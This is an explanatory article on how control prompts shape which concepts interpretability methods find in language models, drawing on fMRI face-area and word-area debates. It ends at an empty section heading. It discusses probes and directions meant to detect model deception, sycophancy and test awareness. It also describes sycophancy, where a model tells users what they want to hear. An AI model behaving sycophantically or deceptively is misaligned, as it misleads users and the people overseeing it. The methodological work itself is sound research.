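# How the choice of contrast set shapes which concepts interpretability finds in language models

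## What a contrast measures, in brains and in language models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained AI models, and much of their work is a search for concepts. To learn how a language model represents deception, for instance, a researcher runs the model on prompts that involve deception and prompts that don't, then looks for what differs inside the model. The prompts with the concept are the target prompts, those without it are the control prompts, or baseline, and together they form the contrast set. Neuroscientists used the same method long before language models existed to find the parts of the brain that respond to faces, to sentences, or to stories about other people's beliefs, and they have argued for three decades over what it proves.

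A contrast yields the difference between two sets of measurements, so the control prompts shape the result as much as the target prompts do. This is easy to forget because researchers usually name the result after the target alone. The terms "face area" and "deception feature", for example, leave out the objects and the honest answers used as controls.

### Subtraction in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which are a slow and indirect sign of nerve cell activity. It measures these changes in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each hold a million or so cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. In the simplest experiment, a volunteer in the scanner looks at faces for a while, then at objects, then at faces again. The researcher averages each voxel's signal over the face periods, subtracts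 its average over the object periods, and keeps the voxels where the difference is statistically significant.

Cognitive subtraction compares brain activity in two conditions. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer, explains that the conditions should share their inputs (such as pictures on a screen) and outputs (such as a button press) and differ only in the mental processing between the two. Subtracting one condition's activity from the other's then removes what they share and leaves the activity due to the process of interest. This relies on pure insertion, the assumption that mental processes are separable and that adding one to a task leaves the others roughly unchanged. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* traces that assumption to cognitive psychology. The assumption can fail in ordinary ways.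 For example, if volunteers pay more attention to faces than to chairs, the difference between the two conditions reflects the extra attention as well as face perception.

Many laboratories now use the subtraction as a first step, called a functional localizer, in which they briefly compare two conditions to find the region that responds more to one of them. At EvLab, a language laboratory at MIT, volunteers read sentences in one condition and pronounceable nonwords in the other. According to EvLab's *How do functional localizers work?*, the control condition has to match the sentences in perceptual features but lack meaning and structure. Ten to twelve blocks per condition, typically of 16 to 24 seconds each, are generally enough. The same volunteer then does a second task, and the researcher measures how the chosen voxels respond to it, because the localizer alone doesn't establish what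 the region does.

### The same subtraction inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of usually several thousand numbers, called activations. Each position in the list is called a unit. Researchers most often read the activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes to the next.

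The method closest to the brain localizer selects individual units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares grammatical sentences with matching ungrammatical ones. The researchers record each unit's activation at the last token of every sentence, take its absolute value, run a t-test between the two conditions, and keep the 1% of units with the largest t-values. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) use stimuli from brain imaging as well as the localizer's logic. To find units involved in reasoning about other minds, they compare ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about a photograph that no longer matches the scene.

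Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few directions, called SAE features, from a large dictionary. Training uses no labels, so researchers add them afterwards. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes the routine, in which researchers collect the tokens on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to write a label for them. They then use a contrast to test the label. For a "deception" feature, they choose which other text to compare with deceptive text and check whether the feature responds more to the deceptive text.

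A linear probe is a classifier trained on labeled prompts. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the input as deceptive (or harmful, or whatever else the labels mark) if the sum passes a threshold. Training chooses the weights that best separate the target prompts from the control prompts, so the probe can use any property that differs between the two sets.

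The difference-of-means direction is simpler still, and it is subtraction in the plainest sense. Write a(x) for the activations on prompt x, T for the target prompts and C for the control prompts. Then

d = (1/|T|) Σ a(x) over x in T − (1/|C|) Σ a(x) over x in C

where |T| and |C| are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. The result d is a list of numbers as long as the activations, and so a direction in the space they span. To score a new input, the researcher projects its activations onto d. Adding d to the activations while the model writes is called steering, and should push the text toward the concept.

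Anything whose average differs between the two sets stays in d, whether or not the researcher had it in mind, and everything else cancels out. If we keep T and replace the control set C₁ with C₂, the direction changes by exactly the mean of C₁ minus the mean of C₂. Two laboratories with identical deceptive prompts and different honest ones will therefore get different "deception directions", and the difference between those directions depends only on the honest prompts.

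Researchers who don't choose a control set still end up using one. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) wanted directions for habits such as backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Backtracking has no natural matched opposite, so they took the average activation over backtracking examples and subtracted the average over the full dataset. If every example counts equally, this gives the same direction as subtracting the average over only the examples without backtracking, though the vector is shorter. The baseline is therefore everything else in the dataset.

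In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write about two million short stories for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite. They assign a direction to each pair rather than to a single concept, because the same concept set against a different opposite can yield a different direction. Their dictionary has an entry for "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking" (collecting the reward without doing the job), but none for "genuine goal pursuit" alone.

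### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

The logic of comparing two conditions is the same in language models as in brains, and so is its weakness. If the conditions differ in several ways, any of those differences could explain the difference in response. Measurement, however, is easier in artificial networks, and *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Chris Olah, 2021) lists the reasons. Researchers can record every unit without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and the units stay the same between experiments. Different laboratories can study the identical network. Researchers can also switch a unit off or set it to a chosen value. This makes ablation possible, in which they switch off chosen units or directions to see what the model can no longer do.

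Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, warned that the fMRI signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition and cannot easily separate task-specific processing from general states such as arousal or attention. He also reported strong blood-oxygen responses in places where the nerve cells were not firing. He thought better scanners were unlikely to help because the limits come from how the brain's circuits work.

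Rerunning a prompt, however, adds no information, because a language model computes the same activations each time it is given the same text. A neuroscientist shows the same face many times because each viewing gives a slightly different reading, and averaging the readings reduces that noise. For a model, the variation that matters comes from the choice of prompts, and only new prompts reduce it. If the control set is badly chosen, the lack of noise only makes the measurement of the wrong difference more precise.

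### One feature, two baselines

As an invented example, suppose a researcher measures the average activation of an SAE feature labelled "deception" and gets 4.0 on deceptive answers, 1.0 on honest factual answers and 3.8 on fiction. A common way to combine two averages into one score is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the average on the target prompts and b is the average on the control prompts. The score is 0 if the two averages are equal and 1 if the feature activates only on the target prompts.

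| Control prompts | Average on controls | Difference from 4.0 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest factual answers | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Half factual answers, half fiction | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Fiction | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The feature is the same in every row. With factual answers as the baseline, the researcher can correctly claim that it responds much more strongly to deceptive answers than to honest factual ones. The fiction row shows that this is poor support for the different claim that the feature detects deception. A better guess is that it responds to any statement that does not describe the real world, regardless of who makes it or why. The middle row is perhaps the hardest to interpret, because its score of 0.25 depends on the mixing ratio the researcher chose. More fiction in the mix would lower the score toward 0.03, and less would raise it toward 0.60.

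Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit, feature or direction responds to target prompts than to a particular set of control prompts, so a selectivity score is meaningless unless that set is stated.

This matters because developers want to use such features and directions as detectors that raise an alarm when a model deceives, when a user makes a harmful request, or when the model has noticed that it is being tested. A detector infers the concept from the activation, which reverses the original inference. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* points out that subtraction shows that a brain area is active during a given mental process. This does not establish that the process is under way whenever the area is active, which would require knowing what else activates the area. In the invented example, a detector with an alarm threshold of 2.5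 would perform very well on a test set of lies and facts, but it would also go off whenever a user asked for a short story.

The other two kinds of detector can fail in similar ways. If the harmless requests in a contrast set are all about recipes and holidays, the resulting direction may track dangerous subject matter in general, and a worried parent's question about bleach will score high. If the target prompts for test awareness come from multiple-choice exams and the controls from everyday chats, the direction may track exam layout more than awareness. A deception detector can also miss deception that does not resemble its target prompts, and people relying on it may then conclude that the model is honest.

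### Three questions behind one difference

"The model has a deception feature" bundles together answers to three separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

The difference a contrast measures might be an accident of the particular prompts. Scherbakov and colleagues tested for this by building directions from only eight stories per side and scoring them on fresh stories. They used AUROC, the probability that a random target input scores higher than a random control input (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The median scores were between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. Yet two directions built from separate batches of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they split the stories for each side into two halves of 500, the directions from the two halves had a similarity above 0.99. So a direction can sort new examples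 fairly well even when much of it is noise from the examples used to build it. Researchers make the problem worse if they choose units and measure their selectivity on the same data, an error known in brain imaging as double dipping.

A repeatable difference between target and control prompts may not be due to the named concept. It can come from a confound, another property that differs between the two sets of prompts. The long dispute over the brain's face area is about whether its response is due to faces or to a confound. In language models, vocabulary is one confound, and it can account for a surprising amount of the difference. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for 201 mathematical concepts, such as "group" and "metric space", by subtracting the average over all the concepts from each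 concept's average. The directions captured how closely related two structures are. Word counts from the same texts captured this equally well or better, and the pattern disappeared once Gangloff removed the part that word counts could explain.

The same directions did not capture which of two structures includes the other. Gangloff did capture a closely related fact, whether a given object is an instance of a given structure, by changing the method. The new method used questions about objects, read the activations at the token naming the object, and took as controls the questions about objects that are not instances of the structure. Several things changed at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the controls alone, but the information was already in the model and the original contrast had averaged it out.

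A researcher may be able to read a concept from activations that play no part in what the model does next. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) cite a neuroscientists' phrase for this problem, "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough classifier could name the objects in a scene from retinal activity, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognizes objects. Researchers have to intervene on a model to test whether it uses the concept, and the results so far differ. When Jamaa and colleagues switched off the units that their false-belief contrast had selected, the models lost no more accuracy on tests of reasoning about other minds than when they switched off random units. Switching off units selected by a contrast between hard and easy arithmetic reduced accuracy on those same tests more.

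Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer separation between kinds of task in six larger models. They used pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, and ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Disabling the top 0.1% for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but a good part of the difference in results may be because Jamaa and colleagues chose units by how active they were, while Han and colleagues chose them by their estimated effect on the answer.

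## Listing the rival explanations first: the dispute over face-selective cortex

The first step in building a contrast is to list everything other than the concept that could produce the difference. Researchers need this list to choose their controls, because each control rules out only some of the explanations. The brain's face area is a good example, because researchers have been proposing rival explanations for its response since 1997, and many of the experiments in the dispute tried to test one of them.

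### What the first face study ruled out

A face is also a round shape with dark spots, a living thing, part of a human body, something people like to look at, and one of many similar things that people tell apart. Any of these properties could make a brain region respond more to faces than to chairs.

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and at assorted common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, responded significantly more to faces. The researchers used that comparison to locate the patch, then measured it in four further comparisons with groups of five people, and it responded more to faces in all four.

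| Comparison | Rival it tests |
|---|---|
| Intact black-and-white faces against scrambled ones | Simple visual features, such as brightness |
| Faces against houses | Seeing many examples of any one category |
| Faces with the hair hidden against human hands | Anything alive or human |
| The same faces and hands, while volunteers watched for repeats | Extra attention to faces, or telling similar things apart |

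No single comparison would have ruled out every rival explanation. Houses, like faces, come in sets of similar examples, but they aren't alive. Hands are alive and human, but few people find them as interesting as faces, so the researchers added a task that made volunteers look closely at both.

That task was not equally hard for faces and hands. *The fusiform face area*, a later review (Kanwisher and Yovel, 2006), describes a stricter test. The experimenters made pairs of faces and pairs of houses in which the two pictures differed either in their parts (eyes and mouth, or windows and door) or in the spacing between the parts. They adjusted the pictures until volunteers did equally well with faces and houses. The face area still responded about three times as strongly during the face task as during the house task.

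The review also describes a way to rule out simple visual features as the explanation. If one eye sees a face and the other sees something else, people perceive the two pictures in alternation. The face area responds more while they perceive the face. The pictures reaching the eyes stay the same throughout, so no property of the pictures can explain the difference.

Bodies were harder to rule out than hands, because several studies found strong responses to headless bodies in the face area. Kanwisher and Yovel responded by scanning with smaller voxels, which revealed two neighboring regions, one selective for faces and the other for bodies. At the usual resolution, a single voxel could contain parts of both regions.

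McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, showed how much the background pictures matter. Faces shown among nonobjects activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain, while faces shown among objects activated only a small region on the right. Flowers also activated both sides when shown among nonobjects but activated nothing when shown among objects, so researchers who had used only nonobjects as controls could have concluded that the brain has an area for flowers.

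### The rival that survived: expertise

None of these controls deals with practice. Most people have spent their lives telling individual faces apart, and almost nobody has done that with houses or hands. The region may serve expert recognition in general, and respond to faces because everyone is expert in them. New pictures can't remove this confound as long as the volunteers have the same history with faces. The experimenter has to find people with different experience, or give it to them through training.

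Tarr and Gauthier (2000), in *FFA*, argue for the expertise account and reinterpret the initials of "fusiform face area" as "flexible fusiform area". Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account*, states more precisely that the area responds strongly to faces because people learn to tell apart many objects that share the same arrangement of parts. Other kinds of expertise, such as reading letters or musical notation, should then engage other regions, and they do. The added precision also makes the account harder to refute, because its defenders can say that a failed experiment tested the wrong kind of expertise.

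Gauthier's early experiments used greebles, computer-made objects with a few parts in a common layout. After people trained to recognize individual greebles, the face areas of their brains responded more to upright greebles than to upside-down ones or to familiar objects. Kanwisher objected that greebles look like faces. If they do, the experiment can't separate the two accounts, since both predict a response.

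The next experiment used pictures of birds and cars, which look like neither faces nor each other. Gauthier says she and Kanwisher designed it together, although Kanwisher chose not to be an author. The team scanned 19 people, each an expert on either birds or cars. The face area responded more to cars than to birds in car experts, and the reverse in bird experts. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the pictures alone cannot explain the reversal. The team estimated that expertise accounted for about a third of the difference between the area's responses to faces and to ordinary objects.

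Kanwisher and Yovel were not persuaded. They wrote that by 2006 one study had replicated the result, another had found only a marginal trend, and a third had found no effect. Even where the effect appeared, faces produced at least twice the response of any object of expertise. They suspected that attention explained the effect, since car enthusiasts look more closely at cars. In the bird and car study, the response increased with expertise only when people had to report where the picture was. The correlation disappeared when they had to identify the bird or car, which required everyone to look closely. Some of the expertise effects were also larger outside the face area than inside it.

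Gauthier answered most of this in 2017. One of the failed replications had measured people's expertise with modern cars and then shown them antique ones in the scanner. Across the published studies of car expertise, the average correlation between people's skill and the strength of their response to cars was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.65. The largest effect in a new study was also 0.54, and the effect was still 0.44 in a tiny patch at the center of the face area. Her group also tested the attention explanation in two studies that gave volunteers a demanding main task to which the cars were irrelevant. The expertise effect shrank in most visual areas but persisted in the middle of the face area. She added that faces attract attention at least as much as cars do, so the objection also applies to the original face contrast.

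The two sides are partly measuring different things. Kanwisher compares the size of the responses to faces and cars, while Gauthier asks whether the response to cars grows with skill. A correlation of 0.54 means that skill is associated with about 29% of the variation between people in their response to cars, but we can't infer from it whether even the best car expert's response to cars comes close to their response to faces. Both findings are probably true. Expertise seems to contribute to what the area does, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole preference for faces.

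Researchers still dispute the greeble findings too. In a 2011 experiment, Brants and colleagues found that the face area responded more strongly to upright than to upside-down greebles even before training, and they concluded that people see greebles as faces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*, suspected that Brants and colleagues had wrongly used a later training procedure instead of Gauthier's original one. They trained 16 students on lopsided greebles, chosen to look less like faces, half with each procedure. The face area's response to greebles increased only in the group trained with the original procedure.

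That result favors expertise only slightly. Each group had eight people, and a significant increase in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. In the group that improved, the face area already responded more to greebles than to other objects before training, as one would expect if greebles look a little like faces.

### Information about everything else

The rival explanations so far disagree about what the region responds to most. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues challenged this focus on the strongest response. They proposed that the ventral temporal cortex represents a face or an object through a pattern of strong and weak responses spread over a wide area, so weak responses also carry information.

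Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. The researchers split each person's data into two halves and computed the pattern of responses across voxels for each category in each half. To tell chairs from shoes, for example, they checked whether the chair pattern in one half was more like the chair pattern or the shoe pattern in the other half. This method was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell only to 94% when they left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. When they used only the voxels that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83%, and better than chance for every category except shoes.

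On this view, a region can respond most to faces and still help to represent bottles. Kanwisher and Yovel had several replies. Two other studies, one in people and one in monkeys, had found that patterns within face-selective patches did not distinguish between kinds of non-face objects. Some of the information could have come from neighboring tissue that shared a voxel with face-selective cells. And some people who lose the ability to recognize faces after brain damage can still recognize objects, so even if the information is there, the brain may not need it for recognizing objects. Finer scanning didn't settle the matter at first. One high-resolution study reported patches inside the face area that responded more to other things than to faces. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* recounts that part of this result had to be retracted because of double dipping.

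In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell give a good reason not to treat either pattern analysis as decisive. They trained a single computational model of vision on photographs from six categories. Its activations reproduced both the results of Haxby and colleagues and those of the human study that had seemed to contradict them. If one system can produce both sets of results, we can't use them to determine which kind of system the brain has.

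The same question applies to SAE features, because a label based on a feature's strongest activations leaves out any information in its weaker ones. A feature might be most active on lies but also help, at lower activations, to represent jokes or hypotheticals. The list of rival explanations should therefore include the possibility that the feature is part of a wider code. Control prompts can show that a feature is active on other inputs, but not whether the model uses that activity.

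### Are face cells tuned to faces?

Recording from single cells avoids the averaging over many cells in a voxel, but whether a cell counts as face-selective still depends on the controls. Kanwisher and Yovel report that in two monkeys, 97% of the visually responsive cells in the face-selective patches responded selectively to faces. The controls in that experiment were bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled pictures. Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman (2022) note that face cells also respond to some extent to clocks, other fruits and single eyes.

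In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) studied those weaker responses by recording from cells in and around the face patches of macaque monkeys while the monkeys viewed hundreds of objects that were not faces. They could predict how face-selective a cell was from its responses to these objects. If the cell were tuned to faces as such, its responses to a teapot and a shoe should reveal little about how much it prefers faces. Features from artificial neural networks trained to recognize objects in general explained the connection, but color and simple shape did not.

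Their explanation uses the same geometry as a direction in a language model. Each picture is a point in a space, positioned by its general visual properties, and a cell responds according to how far the picture lies along a certain direction. Faces lie far along it, and clocks lie part of the way. If the cell is tested only on faces and chairs, it looks like a face detector, when it is responding to something that faces have a lot of.

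Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that cells use a general code for only part of their response. They showed three macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and calculated each cell's preferred direction once from the objects alone and once from the faces alone. If cells use one general code, the two directions should match. They partly matched between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but then the face direction turned away from the object direction. In one face patch, 62% of cells clearly reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions of the space, and cells became sensitive to details that distinguish one face from another. These changes did not occur when the picture showed something other than a face.

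The early response therefore fits the general account, and the later one fits the specialized account. Averaging over the whole response mixes the two. Outside researchers told The Transmitter, in *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), that the work could reconcile the two camps, although one doubted that the switch is necessarily from detecting a face to recognizing whose it is. The work leaves the expertise question open, since a lifetime of looking at faces could have produced a specialized code.

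### Written words, where the controls decide the answer

A region in the left fusiform gyrus has a similar history. It responds more to written words than to checkerboards or strings of consonants. Laurent Cohen, Stanislas Dehaene and their colleagues called it the visual word form area and argued that learning to read tunes it to written words.

Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin disagreed in *The myth of the visual word form area* (2003). They showed that the region is also active when people name pictures or colors, repeat words they hear, or read Braille with their fingers. It looks like a region for written words when the comparison is a checkerboard, but the case is much weaker when the comparison is a picture that the volunteer has to name. A plausible rival explanation is that the region connects what people perceive to sounds and meanings. Cohen and Dehaene replied in *Specialization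 within the ventral stream* (2004) that a region can be specialized for words even if it also responds to other things.

Picture naming isn't a perfect control either. Seeing a picture of a cup might bring its written name to mind, and the control would then include some of the written-word processing it is meant to exclude. The disagreement is partly about which controls are fair, and more scanning with the same conditions won't settle that.

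Smaller voxels have helped, as they did with faces and bodies. In *Does the visual word form area split in bilingual readers?*, Zhan and colleagues (2023) used voxels 1.2 millimeters wide and found that the area consists of several small patches that are highly selective for reading. In people who read both English and Chinese, they also found some patches that responded to Chinese writing and, unexpectedly, to faces. Some of the old disagreement may have come from voxels large enough to mix these patches with their neighbors.

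### Food, a category missing from the list

All of these experiments began with a category that someone had thought of. For years, researchers compared faces, bodies, places and words. If pictures of food appeared at all, researchers usually grouped them with assorted objects. A few studies compared food with other things, but food was not one of the standard categories.

That changed when researchers began analyzing brain responses without choosing a contrast first. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains fMRI recordings of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A highly selective response to food in human visual cortex*, decomposed the responses into a small number of components without using information about what the photographs showed. Four of the components were selective for faces, places, bodies and words,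 as expected from earlier work. Another responded to food. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, found two food-selective regions, and the result held across eight people. They suggest that food was harder to find because it looks so varied (compare a salad with a birthday cake).

A contrast can't reveal a category that is missing from its stimuli. A category that goes unnoticed among the controls can also distort the result. For example, a region that responds to food will look less selective for anything else when the control pictures include food.

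Researchers who start without a contrast still need to list rival explanations when they label what they find. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* suggests that the food responses may reflect a response to objects that people pick up and use on themselves, of which food is one kind. Its experiments found similar responses to tools. The three studies that found food selectivity in the Natural Scenes Dataset reported none for tools, although the photographs include scissors and kitchen utensils. One of the three suggested that this might be because it looked mainly at the underside of the visual cortex, whereas the clearest responses to tools are often on its outer side. The choice of where to look therefore also shaped what the studies could find. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes a search that also avoided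 choosing regions in advance, and it still found only a limited set of categories.

Sparse autoencoders can likewise find a feature that nobody was looking for, but only if the training text contains enough examples of it. The feature's label is still a guess that competes with other explanations of what the feature responds to.

### The list for sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than the truth. Suppose a researcher wants to find a difference-of-means direction for it. The obvious target prompts are conversations in which a user states a false belief, such as that people use only ten percent of their brains, and the model agrees. The obvious control prompts are plain questions on the same subjects that the model answers correctly.

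The researcher should first check that the model answers correctly when the user has expressed no opinion. Otherwise, some of the target prompts will be ones the model would have answered wrongly anyway. Even after that check, the two sets differ in several ways besides sycophancy, and each difference needs its own controls.

| Rival: the direction tracks... | Control prompts that would exclude it |
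|---|---|
| Agreement | The user states a true belief and the model confirms it |
| The presence of a user's opinion | The user states a false belief and the model corrects it |
| Politeness | The model corrects the false belief warmly and thanks the user for asking |
| Praise | The user shares good work and the model praises it accurately |
| False statements | The model writes the same falsehood as a wrong option for a quiz |

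Each control set keeps one rival property and removes the sycophancy. If true agreement scores as high on the direction as sycophantic agreement, the direction probably tracks agreement rather than sycophancy. If sycophantic agreement scores high and all five control sets score low, none of the five rivals can explain the result alone, though a combination might. For instance, a direction that tracks both agreement and falsehood could score highest when the two occur together.

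The praise row needs the most care. Praise for a mediocre poem may be sycophantic, so using it as a control would repeat the problem with greebles, a comparison stimulus that might have contained the concept being tested. The control must use only praise that someone other than the model has judged to be deserved.

Results will often fall somewhere in between. Suppose the direction's average score is 4.0 on sycophantic agreement, 2.0 on true agreement and close to zero in the other control sets. The direction responds to both kinds of agreement, but more strongly to the sycophantic kind. As with car experts and the face area, it makes sense to report both scores. A developer can then see that an alarm based on this direction might go off when the model agrees with a user who is right.

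Researchers may also need to split the concept. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) computed separate difference-of-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. The three directions were distinct, and they could strengthen or weaken each behavior with little effect on the others. A contrast set that mixes sycophantic praise with sycophantic agreement would therefore produce an average of two directions. The researcher has to decide which behavior to look for before filling in the table.

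The table will still omit any explanation the researcher didn't think of, just as the vision scientists' lists omitted food. One easy remedy is to show the two sets of prompts, without their labels, to a few people who don't know the study's purpose and ask how the sets differ. Someone may notice that the sycophantic answers are longer, or that nearly all of them open with "You're right", and the researcher can add each difference to the table as a new row.

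## Choosing the comparison condition: rest, opposite, neutral or closely matched

After listing rival explanations, a researcher looks for control prompts that match the target prompts on the features behind those explanations, so that the features cancel in the subtraction. Brain researchers have used controls ranging from lying still to reading a story that differs from the target story in one respect, and each kind of control leaves something different in the result.

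### Rest is not zero

Many memory experiments have used rest as the baseline, which seems like a natural zero point. Volunteers did a memory task and then lay still, and the researchers subtracted brain activity during rest from activity during the task. They were especially interested in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is needed to form new memories, but in some experiments it hardly seemed to respond.

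Stark and Squire (2001), in *When Zero Is Not Zero*, showed that the choice of baseline could determine whether a brain region appeared active. Volunteers in a scanner looked at new and familiar pictures, rested, and did several easy tasks, such as judging whether a digit was odd or even. The medial temporal lobe was substantially more active during rest than during the easy tasks. Looking at pictures therefore activated the region when compared with an easy task, but the same activity looked weaker, disappeared or even became negative when compared with rest.

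For example, suppose the region's signal is 10 while people look at pictures, 8 while they judge digits and 11 while they rest. The response to pictures is then +2 relative to judging digits but −1 relative to rest, even though the signal for pictures is the same in both comparisons.

The likely reason is that people in a scanner keep thinking when the task stops. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping*, a guide for hospitals that map patients' language areas, warns that memory consolidation and internal language processing continue even in rest periods of about three seconds. Subtracting rest therefore subtracts some language processing. In the guide's example, people made decisions about word meanings, and replacing rest with a control task about tones changed the brain map.

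*A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* points out that a resting patient doesn't have to perceive or do anything in particular, so subtracting rest from a task also fails to remove the activity from perceiving and responding. The experimenter can't check what the patient is thinking about during rest, either.

A language model has no resting state, because it computes activations only while it processes text. The closest equivalents to a rest baseline are subtracting nothing and subtracting the average activation over random text. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by steering models with the plain average activation over example sentences, and separately with that average minus the average over random sentences. A setting counted as a failure if the replies grew to more than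 twice their normal length, which usually meant repetitive or incoherent text. The plain average failed in 58% of settings and the difference in 30%. A plain average includes everything that activations for ordinary sentences have in common, and adding more of that seems to damage the writing.

### Degraded input: sentences against nonwords

The EvLab language localizer, which compares sentences to nonwords such as "florp", uses a control much closer to the target. Both conditions involve seeing letters, turning them into sounds and attending to a screen, so most of that activity cancels. The difference still includes activity from word meanings, grammar and the meaning of the whole sentence, along with anything that meaning brings with it, such as mental images or interest in the topic.

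If the result depended on an oddity of nonwords, a different control should find different regions. Scott, Gallée and Fedorenko (2017), in *A new fun and robust version of an fMRI localizer for the frontotemporal language system*, compared volunteers' brain responses to clips of speech with their responses to clips distorted until nobody could understand them. This contrast found similar regions to the reading version, though it used no letters or nonwords. That is good evidence that the regions don't respond only to reading. It can't separate the response to grammar from the response to meaning, because each control removes both.

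The breadth of the contrast also affects which voxels the researcher selects. Suppose one voxel responds with a strength of 1 each to word meaning, grammar and sentence meaning, while another responds only to grammar, with a strength of 2. The difference between sentences and nonwords is 3 in the first voxel and 2 in the second. A researcher who keeps only the voxels with the largest differences will tend to keep the first and drop the one that responds only to grammar.

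One criticism of the localizer is that it favors voxels that respond strongly and about equally to everything linguistic. If a later experiment finds that all the selected voxels respond to both words and grammar, the way they were selected may be part of the reason. This localizer would be a poor way to find voxels that specialize in grammar, though the criticism doesn't establish that such voxels exist. The same criticism applies to selecting a language model's units by comparing sentences with nonwords. Those units may be good candidates for a general role in language, but finding units that handle only grammar would require a narrower contrast.

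### Matched content: beliefs against photographs

Degraded text would be a poor control for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, because the difference would still include almost everything involved in understanding a story. *People thinking about thinking people* (Saxe and Kanwisher, 2003) used a second kind of story instead.

In a typical false-belief story, a girl leaves her bicycle in the garage and her brother moves it to the garden while she is out. The question is where she expects to find it. In the matching false-photograph story, someone photographs the bicycle in the garage and then moves the bicycle to the garden. The question is where it is in the photograph. Both stories require readers to keep an outdated version of a scene separate from the current one and to answer about the outdated version. Subtracting brain activity during the photograph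 story from activity during the belief story should remove what the two tasks share and leave the reasoning about a mind. This contrast reliably picks out the right temporo-parietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain above the ear.

The photograph of the bicycle in the garage is an imperfect match for the girl's false belief in two ways. It shows where the bicycle was rather than where it is now, and it is accurate. Perner, Aichhorn and colleagues (2006), in *Thinking of mental and other representations*, therefore added stories about misleading signs, such as a signpost that someone has turned the wrong way. Such a sign is wrong about the present, as a false belief is, but involves no mind. The left temporo-parietal junction responded to false signs as well as false beliefs, while the right one responded more specifically to beliefs. The better control changed the interpretation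 of the left region and supported the original interpretation of the right.

The stories also differ in difficulty. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, found that people read the photograph stories more slowly and took longer to answer questions about them. They made the most mistakes on questions about what the photograph showed, and people with a smaller working memory did worse on those questions. Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction tends to fall when working memory is under load, so the region might look selective for beliefs because the photograph stories suppress its activity. Callejas and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it, since they measured behavior and not brain activity.

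*Autobiographical memory and default mode network function in schizophrenia* explains that a difference between two active tasks looks the same whether activity rises in one or falls in the other. Further analysis of that difference cannot show which happened. The study subtracted one active task from another to find activity related to memory, but used a low-level baseline to find decreases. A simple baseline is therefore useful alongside a matched one because it gives both conditions a common reference point.

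Researchers who give these stories to a language model can check for equal difficulty by comparing how accurately the model answers the two kinds of question, though they can't use reading time. If the model gets nearly all the belief questions right but half the photograph questions wrong, the difference in activations may partly reflect whether it understood the story.

### Opposite or neutral text

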